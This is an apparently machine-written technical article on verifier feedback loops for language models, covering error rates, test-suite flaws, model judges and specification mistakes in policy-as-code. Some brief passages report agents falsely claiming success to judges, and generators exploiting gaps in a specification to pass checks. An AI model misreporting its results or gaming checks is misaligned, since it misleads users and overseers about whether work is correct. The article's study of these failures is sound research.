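# Verifier Feedback Loops for Language Models: Rejecting, Explaining, Revising and Abstaining

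## What a verifier feedback loop is

In a verifier feedback loop, a language model produces an output and a separate check accepts or rejects it. A rejected output goes back to the model with the reasons, so that the model can revise it. People build these loops because a language model can write a program, a proof or a work schedule that reads well but is wrong. Many of these tasks have a checker that is far more dependable than the model, such as a test suite, a proof checker, or a program that steps through a plan and confirms that each action is possible at that point.

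The loop has four parts. The *generator* is the language model that writes the output and later revises it. The *verifier* accepts or rejects each output by comparing it with a *specification*, which states what a correct output must satisfy in a form the verifier can check. After a rejection, the *message writer* turns the verifier's findings into a *rejection message* that explains what failed and why. The *controller* assembles the prompts, carries the history between attempts and decides whether to continue. It counts *rounds*, each of which consists of producing or revising an output and verifying it, and enforces a *budget*, the maximum number of rounds (or maximum cost) allowed for one task. In a small system, the message writer and the controller may be only a few lines of code, but a vague message or a badly chosen budget can make the loop work poorly even when the generator and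 verifier are good.

A run ends when the verifier accepts an output and the system returns it, when a person takes over the task, or when the controller *abstains*, which means it ends the loop without returning anything as correct, usually because the budget has run out.

### A graph colouring in three rounds

Graph colouring gives a small example of these parts. The task is to give each vertex of a graph a colour so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, chose it as one of their test tasks partly because colourings are hard to find in general and very easy to check. Their verifier loops once over the edges and compares the colours at the two ends of each. One of their sample rejections is "vertices 1 and 3 were both colored red despite sharing an edge". Suppose the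 verifier returns this rejection for a graph with four vertices and five edges (1–2, 1–3, 2–3, 2–4 and 3–4), where the available colours are red, green and blue.

| Round | Vertex 1 | Vertex 2 | Vertex 3 | Vertex 4 | Verdict | Rejection message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | green | red | blue | reject | Vertices 1 and 3 share an edge and are both red |
| 2 | red | green | blue | blue | reject | Vertices 3 and 4 share an edge and are both blue |
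| 3 | red | green | blue | red | accept | none |

The revision in round 2 resolves the complaint but breaks an edge that had been fine. Vertices 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle and need all three colours, so vertex 4, which touches both 2 and 3, must have the same colour as vertex 1. Turning vertex 1 blue would have been enough to repair the first colouring. Turning vertex 3 blue meant vertex 4 had to change too, which the first message didn't indicate. Real models produce the same pattern. In *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) sent 1,066 messages to GPT-4, each naming one faulty edge. GPT-4 repaired the named edge 94% of the time, yet the loop solved only about 40 of 100 graphs within its budget.

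The specification in the example has three clauses: every vertex has a colour, the colouring uses at most three colours, and no edge has the same colour at both ends. A *sound verifier* never accepts an output that violates its specification. A check that only looped over the edges could accept a colouring that uses four colours, so it is sound for the edge clause but not for the whole task. Soundness does not guarantee that a verifier's rejections are correct, since a program that rejected every output would also be sound.

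A *false acceptance* occurs when the verifier accepts a wrong output, as it would by accepting the colouring of round 2. The probability of this for a wrong output is the false acceptance rate, ρ0. A *false rejection* occurs when the verifier rejects a correct output, as it would by rejecting the colouring of round 3, perhaps because its parser expected "red" and the model wrote "Red". The probability of this for a correct output is the false rejection rate, ρ1. The two rates can differ greatly in the same verifier. When Stechly and colleagues used GPT-4 itself as the verifier in their 2024 tests, it accepted 25 of 382 wrong colourings, a ρ0 of about 6.5%, and rejected 113 of 118 correct ones, a ρ1 of nearly 96%. A verifier with that ρ1 would almost certainly have sent the third colouring in the table back for another revision.

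The budget limits how much of this can happen. In 2023, Stechly and colleagues allowed up to fifteen rejection messages, or sixteen rounds, before stopping the loop. With a budget of two, the run in the table would have ended in abstention, one vertex short of a solution. *Convergence* means only that the loop has reached an output the verifier accepts. If a user needed vertex 4 to be blue but never wrote that down, the run would still converge, but the user would have no use for the colouring.

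### Sampling, training and self-criticism

Some other techniques use the same components, and their results are easily mistaken for results about feedback loops. Repeated sampling, for example, draws many independent samples from the generator and returns any that the verifier passes. Every attempt starts from the original prompt, without feedback, so finding that vertices 1 and 3 clash does not affect the next attempt. Stechly and colleagues tested repeated sampling separately in 2024, with up to 15 or 25 attempts per problem, and on graph colouring it did about as well as the loop. To credit a gain to the rejection messages, researchers therefore have to show first that the extra attempts did not produce it.

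Training on a verifier's verdicts changes the model's weights, so it affects the model's first drafts on later tasks. A feedback loop leaves the weights unchanged, and a rejection can influence the model only through the prompt.

A model can also criticise its own work with no outside check. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, call this *intrinsic self-correction*, to distinguish it from correction using feedback from people, other models, tools or knowledge sources. They had models answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. On a sample of 200 grade-school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. When the researchers instead used the correct answers to decide when to stop, accuracy rose to 97.5%. The answer key acted as a perfect verifier in that second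 condition, but it isn't available for problems whose answers are unknown.

The damage was worse on graph colouring. Stechly and colleagues found that GPT-4 solved 16 of 100 graphs in a single attempt, but only 1 of 100 when it also verified its own answers. In 40 of those runs it produced a correct colouring at some point after a rejection, but as verifier it recognised none of them. These results are from 2023 models, and a newer model may well judge its own work better. Intrinsic self-correction would still differ from a loop with an external verifier, because nothing outside the generator affects the verdict, so a blind spot that produced an error can also hide it.

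### Where the idea came from

The loop is older than large language models. Its clearest ancestor is *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis*, a method for generating programs that satisfy a formal specification. A *counterexample* is a concrete case on which an output violates the specification. *CounterExample Guided Neural Synthesis* (2020) briefly describes how the method uses them. The statement σ(P, x) means that program P behaves as specified on input x. The synthesiser first finds a P for which σ(P, x) holds on some finite set of inputs. The verifier, typically a logic solver, then looks for any input that makes σ(P, x) false. If none exists, P is correct and the procedure stops. Otherwise, the procedure adds the counterexample to the set, and the synthesiser looks for a new program.

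Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, trace the method to program sketching, in which a programmer writes a partial program and a machine completes it. They place it in the same family as Angluin's work on learning automata, where a learner proposes an automaton and receives a counterexample if the proposal is wrong. They also distinguish two kinds of query that a checker might answer. For a *correctness query*, the checker either confirms that the candidate is right or supplies a counterexample. For the weaker *counterexample query*, it supplies a counterexample if it can find one and otherwise reports only that it found none. Only a checker that can answer correctness queries is a sound verifier. A test suite for generated code answers counterexample queries. A failing test exposes a real fault if the test itself is right, but the code may still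 fail on untested inputs after passing every test.

In counterexample-guided synthesis, each new candidate must satisfy the specification on every input collected so far, so a program that the verifier has refuted cannot come back. The procedure must therefore end if there are finitely many candidates, though Jha and Seshia note that it need not if there are infinitely many. This requirement would have allowed the second colouring in the table, because nobody had yet reported the edge between 3 and 4, but it would rule out a third colouring that turned vertex 3 red again. Unlike this older method, a loop built on a language model does not enforce the requirement. The model receives the counterexample as text, and nothing prevents it from turning vertex 3 red again.

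In 2023 several groups built revision loops around language models without further training, and their designs differ mainly in where the verdict comes from. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had a single model write, criticise and rewrite, with a separate prompt for each job and at most four iterations. The gains were large where quality is a matter of preference. In dialogue writing, GPT-4's preference score rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, but its solve rate in mathematics rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. Madaan and colleagues attributed the small gain in mathematics to errors that the model failed to notice, since ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the problems was that everything looked good. The gain exceeded 5% when an external source reported which answers were wrong.

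*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) divides the work among an actor, an evaluator that scores each attempt, and a self-reflection model that turns a pass or fail into written advice for the next attempt. The system keeps the last few pieces of advice, usually one to three, in the actor's prompt. The paper calls this method verbal reinforcement learning, although no weights change. The evaluator varied with the task. For household tasks in a text-based simulation, it could be a simple rule that flagged an agent for repeating the same action or taking more than 30 actions, and with that rule the system completed 130 of 134 tasks. For questions about Wikipedia articles, the evaluator compared each answer with the correct one. Huang and colleagues object to this comparison because the improvement then depends on having the correct answers.

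The third design of that year, *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023), has the model use outside tools. The model consulted a search engine on factual questions and ran its own programs in a code interpreter, then wrote a critique using the tool's results. On one set of questions that require several facts, ChatGPT's overlap with the reference answer scored 52.9 with the search engine and 46.1 without it. A model still interprets the evidence and gives the final verdict, so the verifier as a whole is not sound even when the tool is faultless.

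Self-Refine and CRITIC both return the latest draft when the rounds run out. A caller who sees only the output cannot tell whether it passed the check, so a system built on either method needs an explicit way to abstain. Self-Refine and Reflexion are still current designs. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) lists Self-Refine among the methods that improve answers by using more computation at inference time, and *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) implements Reflexion, with a memory of at most three notes, as one of its agents.

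### LLM-Modulo

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, named the general form of the loop LLM-Modulo and explained where they think its reliability comes from. A language model guesses candidate plans, and a bank of external critics tests them. Hard critics check correctness. VAL, for example, is a program that validates a plan against a formal description of the available actions and their effects. Soft critics, which may be language models, assess qualities such as style and fit with the user's preferences. The system returns a plan only when it passes every hard critic. Until then, a controller combines the critics' feedback into a single prompt for the next attempt. The model also helps translate plans into the formal notations that many critics require.

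In this design, domain experts help write the formal description once per domain, and users clarify the request once per problem. Neither group takes part in the rounds themselves, partly to save their time. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, gives another reason, the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unconscious cues. A person who knows the right answer and keeps prompting until it appears has steered the model there, perhaps without meaning to. Kambhampati suggests asking of any such system whether a person or a program writes the follow-up prompts, who certifies the final answer, and whether the prompts add knowledge about the problem or only urge the model to try again.

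The central claim of LLM-Modulo is that the system's soundness comes from the critics and its completeness from the generator. *Completeness* is the ability to reach a solution whenever one exists, and it depends on whether the model can produce a candidate that passes the critics. The colouring example illustrates this division. If a random draw replaced the language model, each draw would succeed about 7% of the time, because six of the 81 ways to give each of four vertices one of three colours are legal. The loop would often exhaust its budget, but any colouring it returned would be legal. If the generator never used blue, the loop would still be sound, but it would never return a colouring, because the triangle needs three colours.

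Results on planning problems fit the claim. Kambhampati and colleagues report that, with VAL as the critic, the loop solved 82% of problems in Blocksworld, a standard domain about stacking blocks, within 15 rounds of feedback. It solved only about 10% in a version that disguises the names of the actions and objects, because the model rarely produced a plausible plan. In both versions, every plan the loop returned had passed VAL. They also argue that language models cannot plan by themselves, based on results from GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and other models of the time, but the argument about soundness does not depend on that premise. With a better planner as the generator, the loop would solve more problems and the guarantee would stay the same.

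The guarantee covers only what is in the description that VAL checks plans against, which Kambhampati and colleagues expect experts to write with a language model's help. If that description doesn't say that trucks need fuel, the loop will certify delivery plans in which the trucks run out of it.

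## Choosing the verifier and measuring its errors

The guarantee in LLM-Modulo depends on a program like VAL, and few tasks have one. Developers building loops for bug fixes, spreadsheet edits or customer orders usually have to choose among weaker checks, and their choice determines how reliably acceptance indicates a correct output.

### What each kind of verifier establishes

| Verifier | What an acceptance establishes | Main cost | Reasons it can give |
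|---|---|---|---|
| Proof assistant | The proof establishes the theorem as formally stated | Writing theorem and proof in a formal language | The failing step and the goal still unproved |
| Model checker | Every behaviour of the modelled system has the stated property | Building the model; the search may grow too large to finish | A sequence of steps that breaks the property |
| Plan validator | Every action is possible when its turn comes, and the plan reaches the goal | A formal description of the domain | The impossible action and its unmet condition |
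| Test suite | The program behaves as expected on the tested inputs | Writing good tests; running them is usually cheap | The failing input, with expected and actual results |
| Comparison with a reference | The output matches an answer or program that someone already trusts | Obtaining the reference | The difference, which may give the answer away |
| Model judge | A second model found nothing that it counted as wrong | A model call for every check | Criticism of anything at all, whether right or wrong |

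Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, surveyed 20 papers that use verifiers. They classify proof checkers as oracles, because a proof that passes is correct, and unit tests and model judges as imperfect. They are less concerned about false rejections than false acceptances, since a system that samples repeatedly can draw again. False rejections do more harm in a feedback loop, because the feedback then prompts the generator to change a correct output.

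Formal checkers also differ in the questions they can answer. *LLM-based Satisfiability Checking of String Requirements by Consistent Data and Checker Generation* (Chen, Babikian and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of an email address that must contain exactly one "@", must not end in a dot, and must have a dot somewhere after the "@". A short Python function can confirm that a given string meets all three requirements, but it cannot prove that no string has exactly one "@", ends in a dot and has no dot after the "@". An SMT solver can, because it either finds values that satisfy a set of logical constraints or proves that none exist. But solvers struggle with some properties that Python checks easily, such as whether a string is a palindrome, and may return "unknown". A controller needs a rule for "unknown", since treating it as an acceptance would make the loop unsound. Two formal verifiers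 may catch different faults in the same output, so a builder can use more than one.

Comparing outputs with a reference requires a known answer, which is available outside benchmarks when the task is to reproduce existing behaviour. For example, a loop that translates an old program into a new language can run both versions on the same inputs and report where they differ. Model judges need neither a reference nor a formal specification, so they are the usual choice for other tasks, but how well they work has to be measured.

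### Measuring the two error rates

Measuring a verifier's errors requires a sample of outputs from the generator, the verifier's verdict on each, and a label for each from a more dependable source, such as expert reviewers or a much larger test suite. In that sample, ρ0 is the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepted, and ρ1 is the share of correct outputs that it rejected. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same ratios to estimate a judge's error rates from a small labelled dataset.

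*CheckerBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write static-analysis checkers, gives counts for a current model. Its researchers compared the verdicts of Claude Opus 5 with the majority vote of three human annotators. In one set of 100 items the counts were:

| | Annotators accepted | Annotators rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 accepted | 59 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5 rejected | 4 | 30 |

Here ρ0 is 7/37, about 0.19, and ρ1 is 4/63, about 0.06. The verifier's discrimination, J = 1 − ρ0 − ρ1, is about 0.75. A verifier that accepted outputs at random would have J = 0, because it would accept correct and wrong outputs at the same rate.

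Only 37 of the 100 items can be used to estimate ρ0, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 34%. Even if a verifier accepts none of n wrong outputs, this shows only that ρ0 is below roughly 3/n. Showing that ρ0 is under 1% therefore takes about 300 wrong outputs, and if the generator is right 90% of the time, finding that many means labeling about 3,000 outputs. Labeling only the accepted outputs, which are the ones users see, gives the share of acceptances that are right but neither error rate.

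Overall agreement with human labels is a poor substitute for measuring the two error rates separately. In *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026), a GPT-4.1-mini judge that had the reference answers agreed with human annotators on 48 of 50 cases, with one false acceptance and one false rejection. Most of the sampled answers were wrong, and the reported Cohen's kappa of 0.834, a measure of agreement beyond chance, implies that only seven were correct. The false acceptance rate ρ0 was therefore 1/43, about 2%, and the false rejection rate ρ1 was 1/7, about 14%, though seven cases are far too few to estimate ρ1 precisely. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports a similar imbalance on a legal benchmark. Its model judge accepted about 3% of the answers that human raters called incorrect and rejected 15% of those they called correct, often because an answer was consistent with the facts but underspecified.

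### How far to trust an acceptance

Suppose a share p of attempts is correct. The verifier accepts a fraction 1 − ρ1 of those, which makes p(1 − ρ1) of all attempts. It also accepts a fraction ρ0 of the wrong attempts, which makes (1 − p)ρ0. The probability that an accepted output is correct is therefore

p(1 − ρ1) / [p(1 − ρ1) + (1 − p)ρ0].

| Share of attempts correct, p | Trust with ρ0 = 0.05, ρ1 = 0.1 | Trust with the CheckerBench rates above |
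|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 67% | 35% |
| 0.01 | 15% | 5% |

Even if a verifier's error rates stay the same, the outputs it accepts are much less likely to be correct on hard tasks than on easy ones. Wrong attempts outnumber correct ones on hard tasks, so accepting even a small fraction of the wrong attempts can make them a large share of the accepted outputs. A team that tests its loop on easy tasks and then uses it on hard ones will overestimate how often its accepted outputs are right.

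The effect of each error rate is easier to see in odds. An acceptance multiplies the odds that an output is correct by (1 − ρ1)/ρ0, which is 18 for the verifier in the middle column. At p = 0.1, the odds are 1 to 9 before an acceptance and 2 to 1 after it. Eliminating false rejections would raise the multiplier only to 20, and trust from 67% to 69%. Halving ρ0 would raise the multiplier to 36, and trust to 80%. J does not reflect this difference. Exchanging the two rates, so that ρ0 = 0.1 and ρ1 = 0.05, leaves J at 0.85, but acceptances at p = 0.1 are then right only 51% of the time.

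In use, p is unknown, but the controller can measure the verifier's acceptance rate q. Since q = ρ0 + Jp, p = (q − ρ0)/J, which statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen correction. If the verifier with ρ0 = 0.05 and ρ1 = 0.1 accepts 20% of outputs, about 18% of all outputs are correct, and about 79% of the accepted ones are. Dividing by a small J magnifies errors in q. With J = 0.2, an error of one percentage point in q moves the estimate of p by five points.

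### Resampling cannot outrun false acceptances

The trust formula does not depend on the number of attempts. When a system draws independent samples for one task until one passes, the sample it returns is a random draw from those the verifier would accept. More draws make the system more likely to return a sample, but they do not change how reliable that sample is.

Stroebl and colleagues measured this ceiling on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python coding tasks. They used the original unit tests as the verifier and the much larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to label solutions as correct or incorrect. For each model, they collected at least 200 solutions per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task, then counted how many solutions that passed the original tests failed the extended ones.

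The weaker a model was on its first attempt, the more often its accepted solutions were wrong, and the relationship was nearly linear across several model families. For some models, accepted solutions were right less often than GPT-4o's single attempts, so even unlimited sampling could not have matched GPT-4o's accuracy. Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well and write fragile code. The trust formula predicts part of the pattern without that assumption, because a weaker model has a lower p. Most of the effect comes from tasks with poor tests.

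They also found that false acceptances become more likely as sampling goes on. This looks odd at first, since every draw is independent. The explanation is that easy tasks pass early and leave the hard ones behind. Their model of this process has two kinds of task, with values that they took from Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+. Easy tasks make up 58% of the total, and a sample solves one with probability 0.87. On hard tasks the probability is 0.13. The tests accept every correct solution and 25% of wrong ones. From those values one can work out how the odds change after each rejection:

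| Attempt | Chance that the task is hard | Chance that this attempt is correct | Trust if the tests accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 56% | 84% |
| 2, after one rejection | 83% | 26% | 58% |
| 3, after two rejections | 97% | 15% | 42% |

If the penalty for returning a wrong answer equals the reward for a correct one, a third attempt loses more than it gains on average, even when the computation it uses is ignored. In Stroebl and colleagues' HumanEval experiments, five or fewer attempts were best for all four Llama and Code Llama models plotted when the penalty was four times the reward. With larger penalties, the best number of attempts could be zero.

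These experiments used models from 2024 and earlier, and excluded tasks where a solution passed the extended tests but failed the original ones, so ρ1 was zero by construction. The generator also received no rejection messages. A useful message can raise the chance that the next attempt is correct, which fresh sampling cannot do, so later acceptances in a feedback loop may be more reliable than the table suggests. But a message may also help the generator find an output that exploits a gap in the specification.

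### Test suites that reject correct work

Outside short exercises, ρ1 is seldom zero. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real GitHub issues and grades a code change by running tests that the model never sees. Expert engineers screened every problem before its release in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found material flaws in the tests or problem descriptions for 59.4% of them.

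In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution does not need. For example, one problem involves making a diagram tool read Python type hints, and its tests import a function called `get_annotation` that the description never mentions. A correct fix that puts the same logic elsewhere fails with an import error. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description did not specify. The description of one problem in the mathematics library SymPy covers only one of the three issues that the original code change resolved, but the tests cover all three. A further 5.1% had other faults.

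The 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited problems that its model tended to fail. If all the unaudited problems were sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be flawed. The 59.4% is also a share of problems, whereas ρ1 is a share of correct outputs, and some correct outputs will meet a hidden requirement by luck. In a feedback loop, these flaws would also affect the revisions. An import error that names `get_annotation` lets the generator pass by adding a function with that name, which wastes a round but does little harm. The SymPy tests would lead it to change behaviour that the user never asked it to change.

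OpenAI then recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew that advice. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some have tests that are too strict, and others have tests so thin that an incomplete fix can pass. Human reviewers named thin tests as the main issue in 9.4% of tasks, and a review by software agents did so in 4.1%. A test suite can therefore have a high ρ0 on one task and a high ρ1 on another. Running the reference solution through the suite won't reveal excessive strictness, because the tests were developed around that solution. Running several correct solutions by people who have not seen the tests gives a much better estimate of ρ1.

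### Error rates of current model judges

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) used model judges to assess code changes from 35 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified on 250 of its problems, and compared the verdicts with the test results. The table also includes the CheckerBench counts. The values of J for Li's judges are calculated from the two medians in each row.

| Judge | Material | ρ0 | ρ1 | J |
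|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Code changes (Li, medians) | 65.7% | 9.6% | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 mini | Code changes (Li, medians) | 66.0% | 13.1% | 0.21 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Code changes (Li, medians) | 40.0% | 22.2% | 0.38 |
| Claude Opus 5 | One set of CheckerBench items | 18.9% | 6.3% | 0.75 |

At GPT-6 Sol's rates, an accepted code change would be right 66% of the time if half of all changes were correct, and 18% of the time if one in ten were. The true ρ0 may be lower than Li's figures because some of these tests reject correct work, as the OpenAI audit found, and a judge that rightly accepts such work is counted as making a false acceptance. Li treats the test results as a reference standard rather than the truth, and human review of the changes is still to come. Claude Opus 5's better figures come from different material and labels, so they don't show that it is the better judge of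 code.

In 2024, GPT-4 had the opposite fault and tended to reject nearly every correct colouring. A builder cannot assume that a model judge errs in a particular direction.

The error rates also depend on whose work the judge is assessing. Li found that the judge accepts a larger share of failed changes when a more capable agent wrote them. A follow-up with eight configurations of another coding agent on the same problems found the same association (a mean rank correlation of 0.94), while J fell as capability rose. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding about weaker models, because they measured the share of accepted solutions that were wrong, while Li measured the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted. A stronger agent's mistakes may look more convincing, even though it makes fewer of them.

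Upgrading the generator can make earlier measurements of the verifier's error rates inaccurate. When Li corrected a new agent version's scores using the judge's error rates on the previous version, the error in comparing the two versions rose from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. The correction divides any change in the judge's error rates by the old J, so a weak judge magnifies the effect on the corrected score. The same problem probably arises within a single loop. A draft revised three times in response to objections differs from a first draft, so a labelled sample should contain both.

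A low catch rate can also come from the way a system uses its judge. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied their company's food-ordering agent. In one batch of 100 test conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects, and the automatic release gate flagged none of them. The judge had often described such problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote 114 notes about faulty order confirmations or shopping carts, but its scoring form offered only intent, brand voice and personalisation, and 113 of those conversations were marked under brand voice. The gate did not use these marks and responded only to missing responses and failed hard checks. It had ρ0 = 1 on the 23 confirmed defects, and a stronger judge model would not have changed that.

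### Observing the result by a different path

A judge that sees only the generator's account of its work has little to check that account against. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compared three judges with and without the source material. Access to the source raised their F1 scores from 0.19–0.22 to 0.34–0.48, and a Gemini judge with the source scored higher than an Opus judge without it. What a verifier can see may therefore matter more than which model it is.

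The more demanding version of this idea observes the result through a different mechanism from the one that produced it. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) describes how Leni, a commercial AI business analyst, does this for spreadsheets. The generator, Claude Opus 4.6, edits a workbook through a software library that writes formulas but does not calculate them, so it works without access to the values they produce. A server then recalculates the workbook in LibreOffice and reads the values back through a separate path. A model of about 4 billion parameters, which Leni trained for this job, compares those values with the user's request. If it finds a discrepancy, the generator makes a targeted fix and the check runs again, for at most two iterations.

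On 400 tasks from SpreadsheetBench Verified, a public benchmark of spreadsheet editing, this check ran 397 times. It accepted 389 workbooks, of which 357 were correct and 32 wrong. It rejected eight, all of them wrong, and the generator then repaired six. The check therefore accepted 32 of the 40 wrong workbooks (ρ0 = 80%) and rejected none of the 357 correct ones (ρ1 = 0), which gives a J of 0.20. Of the accepted workbooks, 92% were correct, compared with 90% of all workbooks before the check. The full system scored 11 percentage points higher than the bare model. The loop contributed 1.5 of those points, and prompts and other scaffolding contributed the other 9.5.

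The six repairs are the best evidence for separate observation. Most involved formulas that LibreOffice evaluated differently than the generator had assumed, outdated stored values, or formats that changed on recalculation. Rereading the code that wrote the workbook would not have exposed any of these. Dastidar attributes many of the 32 misses to using a language model for the comparison and expects a symbolic comparator would have caught a large fraction of them, but Leni has not yet sorted the misses by cause.

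Dastidar also argues that the model making the comparison should not be the generator. When Opus 4.6 compared the values itself, the number of repaired tasks fell from six to two. That is a difference of one percentage point across 400 tasks, and he advises treating differences below about three points as unresolved. The swap also replaced a specially trained model with a general one, so any effect could come from the training rather than from independence. The evidence for recalculating the workbook is stronger than the evidence for using any particular model to read it. Dastidar is Leni's founder and chief executive, and nobody outside the company has replicated the results.

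### When output and verifier are wrong together

Separate observation catches errors that arise while the generator carries out the task, but not a misunderstanding that the generator and the verifier share. Suppose a model reads the email requirement "a dot after the @" as "a dot somewhere". It proposes the address "a.b@cd" and writes a checker that looks for a dot anywhere in the string. The checker accepts the address, as would an SMT solver working from the same misreading. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that checkers written by a model may be wrong. A parser can confirm that a checker is valid code, but checking whether it tests the right property requires labelled examples. Chen and colleagues' Python checkers passed all such tests on requirements from common programming exercises.

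People and models can also share an assumption. One HumanEval task asks for the positive numbers in a list, but a solution that Stroebl and colleagues examined also rounded each number down to an integer. The people who wrote the original tests had used only integers, so the program passed.

A similar agreement occurs when agents report success they haven't achieved. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether judges could distinguish these false successes from real ones on τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service agents. Across five judge models and several prompts, including one that supplied the full task specification, no combination exceeded an AUROC of 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judges also rated agents that admitted failure as more likely to have failed than agents that falsely claimed success. The confident closing message misled the judges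 as it would a user. A program that compares the final state of the database with the required state avoids this particular error because it does not use the message.

Shared errors do more damage than an average ρ0 suggests. Suppose 5% of wrong outputs come from misreadings of the request that the verifier shares, and the rest are ordinary slips. A verifier that catches 99% of the slips and none of the misreadings has a ρ0 of about 6%, which looks good, but 84% of the wrong outputs it accepts are misreadings. Repeating the check or adding rounds removes slips but leaves the misreadings in place. They show up in a labelled sample only if the labellers work from the user's original request and haven't seen the generator's interpretation of it.

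## Writing down what the verifier should enforce

When the generator and the verifier misread a task in the same way, the error usually comes from the specification. Each rejection pushes the next draft towards the specification, so if the specification is wrong, a more reliable verifier will only enforce the error more consistently.

*Clover* (Sun, Sheng et al., 2024) uses the example of a function that finds the largest number in an array. Its specification needs two clauses, one requiring the result to be at least as large as every element and another requiring it to be an element itself. Without the second clause the specification is *incomplete*, and a program that returns the largest number plus one passes. A *vacuous* specification rules out nothing. If someone mistakenly requires the array to have more than five elements and fewer than three, no input qualifies and every program passes.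 A *mistranslated* specification is precise and can be satisfied, but it describes a different task, such as finding the last element.

### A sentence that loses one word

Many organisations now write their access rules as *policy-as-code*, in a language that a program can enforce, and they increasingly use language models to translate the rules into that language. Suppose a system denies every request that no rule allows, and a model has to translate the rule "patients may see their own records". A faithful translation checks that the person asking is a patient and that the record belongs to that person. If the model drops the second condition, any patient can see every other patient's records.

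| Request | Under the sentence | Under the translation |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, a patient, opens her own record | allow | allow |
| Ben, a visitor, opens Ana's record | deny | deny |
| Ana opens the record of Carl, another patient | deny | allow |

Suppose a loop uses the translation as its specification for who must get access, and the generator's first draft checks whether the person asking is the record's owner. The verifier rejects that draft because the specification lets Ana open Carl's record and the draft does not. The generator removes the check and the verifier accepts. The loop has replaced a correct policy with one that breaches privacy, even though the verifier applied its specification correctly.

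Automatically generated tests may not help. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) describes a pipeline that translates sentences into Rego, the language of a widely used policy engine. A model first extracts the parts of each sentence, such as the subject, the action and any condition, and the pipeline builds both the rule and its tests from them. If the extraction drops the word "own", it will be missing from both the rule and the tests. The pipeline also adjusts the tests to fit the conditions it finds in the rule. A test with Ana's own record and a test with Ben would both still pass.

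The check that exposes the omission searches the original sentence for an ownership phrase such as "their own records", then searches the rule for a condition like `input.resource.owner == input.subject.id`. Here it finds the phrase but no such condition, so it sends the generator an error naming the missing comparison. Once the generator adds the comparison, the rule denies Ana's request for Carl's record.

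With a single prompt and no checks, the model omitted the ownership condition from three of the five policies that needed one. With the full pipeline, the same model omitted none, though zero out of five is compatible with a true omission rate of up to about 45%. Omissions of a status condition, as in "pending orders", fell from four of nine to zero. The comparison also changes everything else in the pipeline at once, and it counts whether a condition is present, which is exactly what the check enforces. The results are good evidence that models drop such conditions and that a simple program can detect the omissions, but weak evidence about how often the repaired policies are right.

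Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy list other faults that compile without errors. A model may turn "the assigned nurse" into any nurse, or translate a prohibition into a default denial that some other rule can override. Each fault needs its own check. Their checks cover ownership and status but not yet times, so a translation of "Patients may see their own records during business hours" could keep the ownership condition but omit the hours without being caught.

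### Faults visible in the specification alone

Some errors can be found without comparing the rules to the original text. Cedar, a policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), has tools that can check whether one policy allows everything another does and, if not, produce an example request that the two policies treat differently. They can also find a rule that never applies or a set of conditions that cannot all be true.

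Two systems build these checks into their loops. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) have Gemini 3 Pro write Cedar policies from an AI agent's instructions, tool descriptions and policy documents. Cedar's tools check the policies for syntax errors, vacuous rules and conflicts, and return any problems to the model, which can retry up to three times. A second model judges whether the policies match the source text. *AutoCedar*, by Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), tests each condition as soon as it is written. Each condition must allow at least one request but not all requests, and the conditions that together grant access must be able to hold at the same time.

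As Vatsa and colleagues point out, these checks detect only conditions that cannot be correct. The mistranslated patient rule passes them because it allows Ana and denies Ben. The checks take little effort and are worth running first, but they miss most mistranslations.

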